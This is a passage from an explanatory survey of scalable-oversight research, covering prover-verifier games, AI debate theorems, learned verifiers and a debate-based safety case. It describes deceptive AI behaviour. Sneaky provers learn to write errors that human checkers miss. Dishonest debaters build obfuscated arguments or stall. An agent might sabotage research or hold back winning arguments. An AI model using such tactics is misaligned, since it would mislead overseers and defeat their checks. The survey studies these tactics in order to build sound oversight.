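| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer but no valid proof for more than a third of the pairs. Verifier feedback helped, but it took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. Adding the first few steps of Euclid's method to the transcripts was more effective. The resulting models could also prove answers for some pairs that need more steps than the transcripts showed.

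The task was very easy for the verifier, which could have computed the answer itself with Euclid's algorithm. The verifier also sends the prover no queries, so the proof is an ordinary NP certificate. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn to prove things that its verifier could not work out. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, in this work, its own model.

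### Why the verifier has to commit first

Three years earlier, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had trained both the prover and the verifier in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In a **prover-verifier game**, one neural network, the prover, sends a message to another, the verifier, which answers a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes". This pushes the prover to help the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and to deceive it when the correct answer is "no". Irving and colleagues relied on a second debater to expose deception. This game has only one prover, and the hope is that the verifier will learn which messages it can check.

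This kind of training tends towards an equilibrium, so Anil and colleagues asked when an equilibrium is also a complete and sound proof system. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will then choose its best response. The players may also commit before or after they see the question. These choices give eight versions of the game, which fall into four groups.

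| Order of moves | Is every valid proof system an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a valid proof system? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Yes | Yes |
| Both commit together, before seeing the question | Yes | No |
| The prover commits first, then the verifier, and then they see the question | No | No |
| The verifier sees the question before it commits | No | No |

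If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose "always say yes" when the answer is "yes" and "always say no" when the answer is "no". It would then be right every time without learning to check anything.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send useless messages. Suppose half of all claims are true. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. If they reveal everything, it gives true claims a 100 per cent chance and false ones 0. The average is 50 per cent either way, but the prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The prover avoids this unlimited penalty on false claims by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flooding the zone", after the propaganda tactic.

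If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a valid proof system is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful. A verifier that commits first can avoid the second equilibrium by adopting a sound way of checking proofs, since the prover's best response is then to supply correct proofs where they exist. The 1985 definition uses the same order: the verifier follows a fixed program, and soundness must hold against every prover. The theorem assumes that the verifier can implement some valid proof system.

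In practice, calculating how the prover would respond to every possible change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues therefore trained the two networks in alternation, which aims for a Nash equilibrium, and checked afterwards whether the verifier had learned a sound method. In one task, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to identify the colour of the plus. The verifier could see only part of the image, so the prover had to send it a position to look at. The prover learned to send the position of the plus when the plus was the colour it was arguing for. Otherwise, it sent the position of the most misleading patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

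A verifier can be accurate in training for the wrong reason, for example because the prover's false messages share some quirk that the verifier can detect. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used a powerful optimiser, without the prover, to search for messages that the verifier would accept. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and its precision was perfect against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover whose goal was always to make it answer correctly. Under the same attacks, this second verifier accepted every false claim.

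### Longer conversations

In these games the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, as with an NP certificate. Later work added more provers and rounds. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues developed *Merlin-Arthur classifiers* to make classification decisions easier to interpret. Competing provers select features of an input, and the verifier classifies the input from those features. This setup corresponds to the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the verifier can toss coins while checking the certificate.

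In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) put all these games, including debate, into one framework. They also show that Anil and colleagues' theorem holds only for a restricted set of strategies, such as those in which the prover never uses randomness. Without those restrictions, for some problems a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium, nor an equilibrium a valid proof system.

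They solve this by scoring both players on the verifier's worst-case error. A verifier that a prover can reliably fool on just one input in a million has an average error of one in a million but a worst-case error of 1. In their game, *nip*, the prover and verifier can exchange any number of messages. The verifier's loss is its worst error on true claims plus its worst error on false ones. The prover's loss is the first of these minus the second, so the prover gains when the verifier accepts, whether or not the claim is true. With these losses, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first.

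The theorem reduces the problem of finding a proof system to that of finding an equilibrium, which is still difficult. A finite set of examples may not include the worst case. One remedy is to train an adversary to look for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day analyse this approach but didn't use it in their experiments.

They also define a version with two provers who cannot communicate, and zero-knowledge versions. In principle, their single-prover game can settle every problem in PSPACE and their two-prover game every problem in NEXP, as in the theorems of 1989 and 1990. These results hold for ideal players and don't predict what networks will learn.

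The first experiment used pairs of graphs with about ten points each, and the verifier had to decide whether the two were isomorphic. In nip, the verifier learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly with the prover's help. A simple method for this task is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The one-message game, in which the verifier can't question the prover this way, brought no improvement. Debate and the two-prover game brought none either, probably because the method is harder to learn with more provers. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn how to use the help.

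The second experiment was closer to real oversight. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program matched an English description, and the prover was the stronger GPT-4o. Each correct program had a counterpart with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, verifiers in the single-prover and two-prover games were about 11 per cent more accurate than one trained without a prover. Most of the games also reduced the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts.

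The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks. The training method used only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly, and the verifier trained alone rarely accepted anything. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by sometimes replacing the verifier's guess with the true answer, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate. The correction also improved worst-case performance in every game, especially in debate.

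### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Earlier in 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) had used a prover-verifier game for a more practical purpose. Training language models to get more answers right can make their solutions harder to follow, so the paper aimed to make solutions to school mathematics problems *legible*, meaning clear and easy to check.

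The verifier is a smaller model than the prover and learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover has two roles. In the *helpful* role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, and in the *sneaky* role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates the same way.

Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. The helpful prover might write that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 70 = 26. The sneaky prover might write that 12 × 8 = 94 and 94 − 70 = 24, and surround the false step with correct ones. Once the verifier learns to check multiplication, the sneaky prover has to make a different kind of mistake, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that are easy to tell apart from the sneaky ones.

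Training alternates between the verifier and the provers over several rounds. The verifier learns from the provers' solutions, and the provers then learn to convince the new verifier. In each round, the models restart from their original state but train on material from all rounds so far, so the verifier still learns from earlier tricks. As training progressed, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool.

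Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. This suggests that writing for a small model also makes solutions clearer for people, even though no people took part in the training.

People judged the sneaky prover's solutions *less* accurately as training went on. The small verifier had learned to resist the sneaky prover, but the human checkers had not, and the sneaky prover had become better at writing errors that people miss. The training therefore helps a reader who knows that the helpful prover wrote the solution. A reader who can't trust the model is worse off if it behaves like the sneaky prover, and interactive proofs are meant for provers that can't be trusted. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that all such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that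 this skill might carry over to manipulating people.

Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. The model trained in the game solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*.

### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute the loss to making one prover both find the answer and explain it in a form that a small model can check. They split these jobs between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and its training then stops. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and has to keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and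 writes a convincing argument for a different one.

When the verifier commits first, the game is provably at equilibrium if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever it is correct, and the verifier rejects every possible incorrect solution. The proof of the last condition relies on the sneaky translator. If the verifier accepted any incorrect solution even partly, the sneaky translator could get a higher reward by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

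Kim and Lee tested the idea with two fairly old and small models, Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 new problems in school mathematics, 57.0 per cent of the solver's solutions and 56.9 per cent of the translated ones were right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A single prover trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3 per cent of the time.

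Translation evidently reduces accuracy very little, but this is almost guaranteed when the translator has to copy the answer. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. They became shorter and more structured, and in the second round the sneaky translator took longer to find arguments that worked, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also point out that the single prover had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, which may explain much of its poor result. If so, letting a prover reason privately before it writes might reduce the legibility tax without a separate translator.

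### What we can know about a learned verifier

Kim and Lee's theorem, like the earlier ones, describes an equilibrium in which the deceiver would have found any weakness in the verifier. Real training stops before that point, so a learned verifier has been tested only against the provers from its own training and whatever attacks researchers have tried since. By contrast, the program that checks greatest common divisors will reject wrong answers from any model that anyone builds, because the proof of its soundness doesn't depend on the prover. A more capable prover is more likely to find any weaknesses that remain in a learned verifier, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their frozen verifier might still accept some false proofs that are hard to find.

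A verifier can also fail just because the questions get harder. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used existing language models in both roles without further training. The prover defends an answer to a multiple-choice question, and the verifier challenges its weakest point until it accepts or rejects the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 77 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers without revision. Of these, 84.2 per cent were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the remaining answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, acceptance by some of the weaker verifiers didn't indicate that an answer was correct, and sometimes the accepted answers were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues say that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to this setting.

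Researchers who train verifiers reply that most tasks have no fixed verifier to use instead. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a program that must meet a description in ordinary English that partly depends on unstated knowledge about the world. Nobody can turn such a description into a formal specification, so nobody can prove that a checker for it is sound. Hammond and Adam-Day expect proof systems to reach practical tasks only if the verifier can learn the protocol.

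Learning theory supports this reply up to a point. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how to learn a verifier that never accepts a faulty argument. Suppose one of a million candidate rules judges arguments correctly. To be safe, the learner can accept an argument only if every rule that still fits the examples would accept it. But each example of a correct argument may eliminate only one rule, so the learner may need close to a million examples before it stops rejecting good arguments. If the learner is allowed to accept a bad argument occasionally, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

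Those results assume that the arguments always come from the same source, but a prover adapts to its verifier. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its verifier judges an argument step by step, and an expert then points out the first faulty step, if any. The paper counts *soundness mistakes*, in which the verifier accepts a faulty step, separately from *completeness mistakes*, in which it rejects a good one.

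Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules. A verifier that accepts a step only when all the remaining rules accept it makes no soundness mistakes, but it may reject up to 1,023 good steps. A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 10 mistakes, because each one eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, but all 10 may be soundness mistakes. Balcan and colleagues find the best possible trade-off between these extremes for any set of rules. In some cases, allowing one more soundness mistake can prevent arbitrarily many completeness mistakes.

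These limits hold for any sequence of arguments, including arguments a prover has adapted to the verifier's earlier decisions. They are the closest that a learned verifier has come to soundness against every prover. But they limit only how many mistakes happen, not when they happen, and even one may be unacceptable in a contract or a million-line program. They also require the correct rule to be among the candidates and an expert to find the first faulty step, which people may be unable to do when a model is more capable than they are.

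Balcan and colleagues also show that a verifier can make soundness mistakes many times more often if it learns only from recordings of an expert checking a model's work than if it learns from its own conversations with the model. This can happen because, when the learned verifier rejects a step that the expert would have accepted, the model may respond in a way that never appears in the recordings.

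A verifier of this kind can be useful even if the model it checks is weak. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of producing a correct next step, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of 44 attempts will be correct, and the verifier only has to pick it out. Repeating this at each step can turn a model that rarely completes a correct argument into one that usually does.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, suggest a compromise. The verifier can be a person or a model and can ask anything, but the only questions that count as evidence are checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover does. For example, if a conference schedule has 20 requirements and violates at least one, checking a requirement at random will find a violation with probability at least 1/20. The verifier accepts only after enough of these checks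 have passed. As with the 400-passage contract, random checks are a slow way to find a single fault, so the method is more useful when each check exposes a false claim with high probability. Zhang and colleagues leave users of the protocol to prove how high that probability is, so each new task again needs someone who can analyse its checks.

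## The case that the theorems are only an analogy

The proposals for debate, single provers and trained verifiers all start from a theorem and aim to bring AI systems closer to its conditions. Sceptics think real systems are still too far from those conditions for us to learn much about their safety from the theorem. They can cite the paper that introduced AI debate, in which Irving and colleagues proved that DEBATE = PSPACE and then wrote that their complexity arguments "are analogies only". The guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to Sedoc and colleagues' conversations between language models, because a model acting as prover may make up facts or defend a wrong answer persuasively, and one acting as verifier may miss a flaw or reject a good argument.

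The table compares each element of an interactive proof with its counterpart in AI oversight.

| Element | In an interactive proof | In AI oversight | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An object belongs to a defined set | A question in ordinary language, such as "Is this plan safe?" | A definition of the correct answer |
| Verifier | A fixed program that runs in polynomial time | A person, or a model that imitates one | A procedure that people can analyse in advance |
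| Prover | An ideal party that can prove every true claim | A trained network | Completeness, since the network may know an answer but fail to prove it |
| Soundness | A limit on error that holds against every prover | An error rate measured on test questions, or an opponent who objects to lies | Protection against provers that nobody has tested |
| Randomness | Coin tosses that the prover can't predict | Random spot checks, or an opponent who chooses what to challenge | A known chance of catching a lie |
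| Rounds | As many as the proof needs, with repetition to reduce the error | A few turns, before the judge tires or the models lose track | Errors that shrink at a known rate |

### A question with no agreed answer

A proof system is always defined for a particular set, such as the set of all pairs of graphs that are not isomorphic. Completeness is a condition on the members of the set, and soundness is a condition on everything outside it. Without the set, neither condition is defined, because nothing determines which claims the verifier should accept.

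People who ask whether a plan is safe have no such set. Suppose an AI system proposes an update to the software that controls a hospital's power supply, and everyone agrees the update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout. One engineer calls that safe and another doesn't. They agree on all the facts, so even an all-powerful prover has no fact left to prove to them.

The debate theorem avoids this difficulty because it starts from a problem that already has right answers, and the judge is chosen to suit that problem. For counting primes, for example, the judge can add and can test whether a number is prime. Developers instead start with a human judge and hope that the winning answer is true. The theorem doesn't support that hope, because for a judge that nobody designed for the question, it establishes only which answer optimal debaters can defend against every reply.

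Irving and colleagues saw part of this problem. They pointed out that we can't reward both debaters whenever both are honest, because we have no prior definition of honesty to base the reward on. The two debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. The game therefore relies on competition instead of a definition. They also warned that their theoretical result may not hold if people can't formalise their criteria for judging.

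The experiment with handwritten digits in "AI safety via debate" could be scored because every image came with a label. An honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels that the judge saw, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. To calculate such a figure for debates about whether plans are safe, people would first have to agree on which plans are safe.

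### Human judges and polynomial time

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an online post, ranks oversight methods by the hardest class of problems they could solve with optimal models. It assumes that a person can reliably solve the problems in P and nothing harder. One reader objected that he could solve any logical puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although such puzzles are among the hardest problems in NP when they can be of any size, and that he could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits", he wrote. A complexity class limits how fast running time grows with the size of the problem, so it is little help in predicting whether a person can judge a particular debate in one afternoon.

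Another reader used the same theorems to argue that they don't apply to real machines. If PSPACE is larger than P and no machine we can build solves problems outside P, then nobody can build the theorem's optimal debaters. A safety argument about those debaters would not cover debaters we can build.

Extra rounds also help less than they do in a proof. Repetition makes a wrong verdict less likely in a proof because each round uses fresh random coins, but a language model that misses a mistake because it doesn't know enough chemistry will probably miss it in every round. Sedoc and colleagues attribute their weaker verifiers' very poor results on Humanity's Last Exam to this kind of ignorance.

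Finally, the verifier in a theorem is a program with no interests, but a human judge may prefer a convenient answer to a true one. *The limits of AI safety via debate* points out that using debate for safety assumes a final judge who cares about alignment.

### When the truthful answer wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked when the best strategy in a debate is to give the true answer. In their model, which they call *feature debate*, a list of facts describes the world completely. Both debaters know all the facts, while the judge knows only how likely each combination is. The debate goes as follows:

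1. Each debater answers the question with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a plan is safe.
2. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each, until each has revealed N facts. The judge can check any one fact, so lying about facts doesn't pay.
3. The judge works out the expected answer from the facts revealed so far. The debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

For example, a plan might have ten steps and be safe only if every step is safe. The judge starts by giving each step an even chance of being safe, and each debater may reveal three facts. If the seventh step is dangerous, the debater who answers that the plan is unsafe wins easily by revealing that step, because nothing the opponent reveals can change the judge's mind.

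Now suppose that all ten steps are safe, so the true answer is 1. The honest debater reveals three safe steps, and the opponent reveals facts unrelated to the plan. Seven steps remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that the plan is safe at 1/2⁷, or about 0.008. A debater who gives the true answer loses to one who answers 0.008, and two optimal debaters would both answer 0.008 even though they know the plan is safe.

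Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer always wins a debate if it depends on no more facts than the honest debater can reveal to the judge. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

They describe two other ways an honest debater can lose. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of steps have some property, the judge's confidence stays at 50 per cent until the last step is known. A dishonest debater can also stall, for example by revealing that an alarm went off during a test. The honest debater then has to spend several turns showing that the sensor was faulty, and the debate may end before it returns to the main question.

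Debates do better when each fact counts for or against the answer independently of the others, as when weighing the pros and cons of a car. Each debater then reveals its strongest facts, and the judge's remaining error depends only on how much the unheard facts on one side outweigh those on the other. Irving and colleagues likewise expected debate to work perfectly when considerations add up, and were unsure about other cases.

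Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing real debates by changing who speaks first. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test doesn't catch every failure. In the debate about the ten safe steps, for example, the judge ends at 0.8 per cent whichever side begins.

These failures count against a debate in which the players can only list facts. In the 2018 game, the honest debater could simply claim that all ten steps are safe and challenge the opponent to name a dangerous one. The opponent could not, so the honest debater would win after a single exchange. The halving debate handles the odd-or-even question in a similar way. Kovařík and Carey say that such high-level claims seem critical to the success of debate, but they left them out to keep the model simple. Their judge also does not account for debaters choosing their evidence strategically,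 so it draws no conclusion when the opponent talks about something else.

### Questions that don't come apart

A high-level claim helps only if the debaters can narrow it down to something the judge can check. Some alignment researchers doubt that this is possible for most important questions. They accept that some work divides well, as on a production line or in a competitive market, but they object to relying on such division for everything. Solving alignment this way would require splitting the problem into parts, then splitting each part again, and a single part that people can't split could defeat the attempt.

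They also expect large groups of helpers to pass on persuasive errors. In a huge hierarchy where each helper answers a small question and reports to the one above, one helper might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is striking enough, the next helper passes it on, whether or not it is true. Among the many such messages in a very large hierarchy, the ones that helpers are most likely to pass on reach the top, and this can happen even if every helper means well.

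Others reply that these fears come from experience with companies, where people compete for credit and have different interests, and that copies of a single model with a shared goal might cooperate much better. The critics answer that even small start-ups whose staff share a goal have a lot of trouble coordinating.

The worry about persuasive errors applies more to amplification than to debate, because a debater gains by exposing an opponent's false message. The worry that some questions can't be split into smaller ones applies to both. If a judgement rests on an overall impression that nobody can break into parts, the debaters can't narrow their dispute to a smaller question.

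### One premise among several

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how defenders of debate can accept most of these objections and still use the theorems. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Irving is one of the paper's four authors, who all worked at UK AISI.

They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains it through debate, and the safety case makes four main claims:

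1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is at work, because debates continue to check its actions and the company keeps training it on the results.
4. An agent that makes so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Mathematical proofs support only parts of claims 1 and 2. For claim 1, a proof would show that debaters with realistic computing power *can* play this well. The company would still need evidence that its training method finds such debaters. It would also have to show that the models haven't avoided making winning arguments to stop training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to show this reliably. Claim 4 depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a paper without detection,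 and on whether the resets prevent it from spreading those actions over several papers.

Claim 2 needs a standard of truth, and here Buhl and colleagues face the problem of the missing definition. They replace the truth with the output of an imaginary computation called M, which sets out every possible argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about every line. M is far too expensive to run, but it is definite enough for a theorem. One can try to prove that a debate gives the same answers as M, or as a slightly altered version of it. To get from M to the truth, the safety case needs further premises:

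- Arguments of this kind lead to the truth. They may miss some truths, such as which experiments are promising, that researchers know from experience but can't derive step by step. They may also support falsehoods, because a debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument while each judge sees only one part.
- The human judges make no large systematic errors.
- The model that simulates the judges does so faithfully.
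- Small changes in the probabilities that M works with don't change its answer.

Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions that involve value judgements. The agent could estimate the chance that the hospital update causes a blackout, but not decide whether that chance is acceptable. Even with this restriction, they conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

A sceptic could agree with all of this and dispute only whether anyone can establish the other premises. The safety case makes that disagreement more useful because researchers can study each premise separately. For instance, they can compare human judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, or keep training one debater against a fixed opponent to see whether the opponent had missed a better strategy.

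### Ruling out designs

Theorems about ideal parties are most useful when they show that a method fails, because better training won't fix a method that fails even with optimal provers and a flawless judge. Anil and colleagues' theorem, for example, is a reason not to let a verifier see the question before it commits to a strategy. Kovařík and Carey's ten-step plan is a similar reason to avoid debates in which the players can only list facts.

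Impossibility theorems also have limits, because they usually show that no method works for *every* question of some kind, and the questions people actually ask may be easier. For example, Chang and colleagues' result about oracles did not rule out Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations.

A positive result about ideal parties is weaker evidence, but it is still some evidence. In the discussion of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the reader who objected to treating people as polynomial-time machines also defended the study of optimal models. He said he trusts a training algorithm more if someone has proved that it would find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power, even though nobody has either.

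An analogy can also suggest a useful format without guaranteeing that it will work. In one of Sedoc and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 defended its answers to graduate-level science questions to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model accepted 43 per cent of the answers without revision, and 97.6 per cent of those were correct, a rate 34.8 percentage points higher than for the rest. No theorem predicts these figures, and the same format failed with weaker models on harder questions, so anyone who relies on it has to measure its accuracy again for each new pair of models and kind of question.

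## Can an honest debater find the flaw in a false argument?

The 2018 debate theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob always had a false count to challenge, but he could recognise it only because he could count the primes in each half himself. A trained network has limited computing power, so it may detect that a total is wrong without being able to identify which half contains the error, and then it can only guess.

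### Human debates about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They accepted only judges who passed a test of careful reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could not solve the problems themselves.

The dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules made each side list its claims and then continue the debate on one disputed claim. Others combined true claims into a misleading whole, so the rules let an opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion. Others changed the meaning of their words halfway through, so the rules added cross-examination. Nobody can copy a human debater from an earlier point in the debate, so a teammate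 who had seen only the earlier part answered the questions.

Researchers found no solution to **obfuscated arguments**, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can tell which of the many plausible steps is faulty.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

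Barnes and Christiano thought that Bob might still win this debate by explaining to the judge that factoring is very hard, so the failure to find a factor proves little. They found no comparable argument for physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could obfuscate every problem they had studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, and the only way to find the flaw was to look at every step.

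Honest arguments in the same debates were just as unwieldy. Two of them had already reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a single step was between about 100 per cent confidence and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of the step to side with the honest debater.

### One wrong step in 1,024

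Alice can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues for two claims, "A" and "A implies F". In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of her two claims is false, and anyone unsure about A can't tell which one. Barnes and Christiano show how she can split each claim again using a new statement, which gives her four claims, exactly one of them false.

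If Alice splits her argument in half ten times, she has 1,024 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows a wrong step exists, but at each split he has to guess which half contains it. His chance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. With twenty splits, it is less than one in a million.

Now suppose Alice is honest and gives a sound argument with 1,024 steps. A dishonest Bob can say exactly what the honest Bob said before, that one of the steps must be wrong but he can't tell which. The judge hears the same two speeches in both debates, and any step she checks is almost certainly right. She can either trust long arguments and be fooled by the dishonest Alice, or distrust them and reject the honest Alice's true conclusion.

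Honest debaters will often need such long arguments. An expert may be right to be 90 per cent confident because of concepts and instincts acquired over years, which may not translate into a few steps that a layperson can check. The sound argument for the layperson is then structured differently from the expert's own reasoning, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at spotting an error in it.

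Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate would reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP whose verifier can toss coins. In practice, the argument must be short enough for someone to search completely, or robust enough that a false one has to contain many errors.

### Writing out every step

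One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater first write out a complete argument in terms the judge can follow, so that the opponent can quote the faulty passage. This works for any argument short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) developed a theory of such debates. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, as in doubly efficient proofs with one prover, and wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

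The simplest of their protocols has three moves:

1. Alice writes down every step of a computation, including the answer she expects a person to give to each question that comes up.
2. Bob carries out the computation himself and names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person if the step involves a human judgement.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob finds it because he can do every step himself. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

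This protocol is a form of cross-examination, because the judge reads only a small part of what Alice wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination, which narrows the dispute by repeated halving, as in the debates about long simulations. The judge must then read a full record of the computer's memory in each round, so this version suits computations that need little memory.

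The single-prover protocols fail on a contract with one bad passage among 400, but this protocol handles it easily because Bob reads the contract and names the passage. The protocol also blocks Alice's trick with RSA-2048, because she would have to write down about 10³⁰⁸ trial divisions, one for every candidate up to the square root of the number. An honest opponent can instead write out a fast primality test, which anyone can rerun.

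Alice can also supply the plan for solving a problem, as long as she justifies it in steps that people could check in full if they had the time. With this extension, the protocols cover the analogues of NP and MA for computations that consult people. Doubly efficient debate therefore reaches the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, but doesn't go beyond it.

### Twenty million judgements

People don't all give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which Alice has to predict whether people would say that each study has a clear flaw. In the protocol for noisy judgements, she states the probability that a person would say yes, such as 75 per cent. She and Bob then each supply a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine which answer the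 computation uses, so neither of them can choose a convenient one. If Bob thinks that a probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to a large number of people.

Alice could still try to cheat a little at every step. The theorem rules this out by requiring a *Lipschitz condition*. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by up to δ changes the probability that the final output is "yes" by less than K times δ. If the computation outputs the answer to one randomly chosen question, K is about 1. If it asks 1,000 questions and outputs "yes" only when every answer is "yes", K is at least 632, because lowering the probability of each "yes" from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the probability of a final "yes" from 100 to 37 per cent.

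The number of people the judge has to ask depends on K. In the proof, d is 150K, rounded up, and the judge collects 192·d²·log 100 answers, where the logarithm is the natural one. Even with K = 1, this comes to

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

human judgements to settle a single disputed step. Alice loses if the measured share of "yes" answers differs from her figure by at least 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. The number of judgements grows with the square of K, so K = 10 would take about 2 billion. For this effort, the theorem promises that an honest Alice wins at least 60 per cent of the time and a dishonest one at most 40 per cent. Anyone who wanted to be 99 per cent sure of the verdict would have to repeat the debate more than 100 times.

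The proof requires so many answers partly because its margins are generous. With d = 30 instead of 150, the same reasoning gives an honest Alice a 60 per cent chance of winning and limits a dishonest one to 43 per cent, and the judge needs about 800,000 answers. A sharper statistical inequality reduces that to about 130,000, but any protocol that must measure opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point needs a very large poll. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. That version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust if in doubt.

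The protocol is impractical as written, but the theorem is useful because the number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument. A computation with a billion steps needs no more judgements than one with a thousand. The theorem also shows that noise in human judgement doesn't by itself give liars an advantage, provided that K is small. The protocol saves judgements only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which rules out the computation that needs 1,000 "yes" answers. A developer could still copy the format with a panel of 100 people, but they would measure a true share of 75 per cent only to within about 9 percentage points. Alice could then tell small lies undetected, and the theorem would no longer apply.

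### Human intuition and machine intuition

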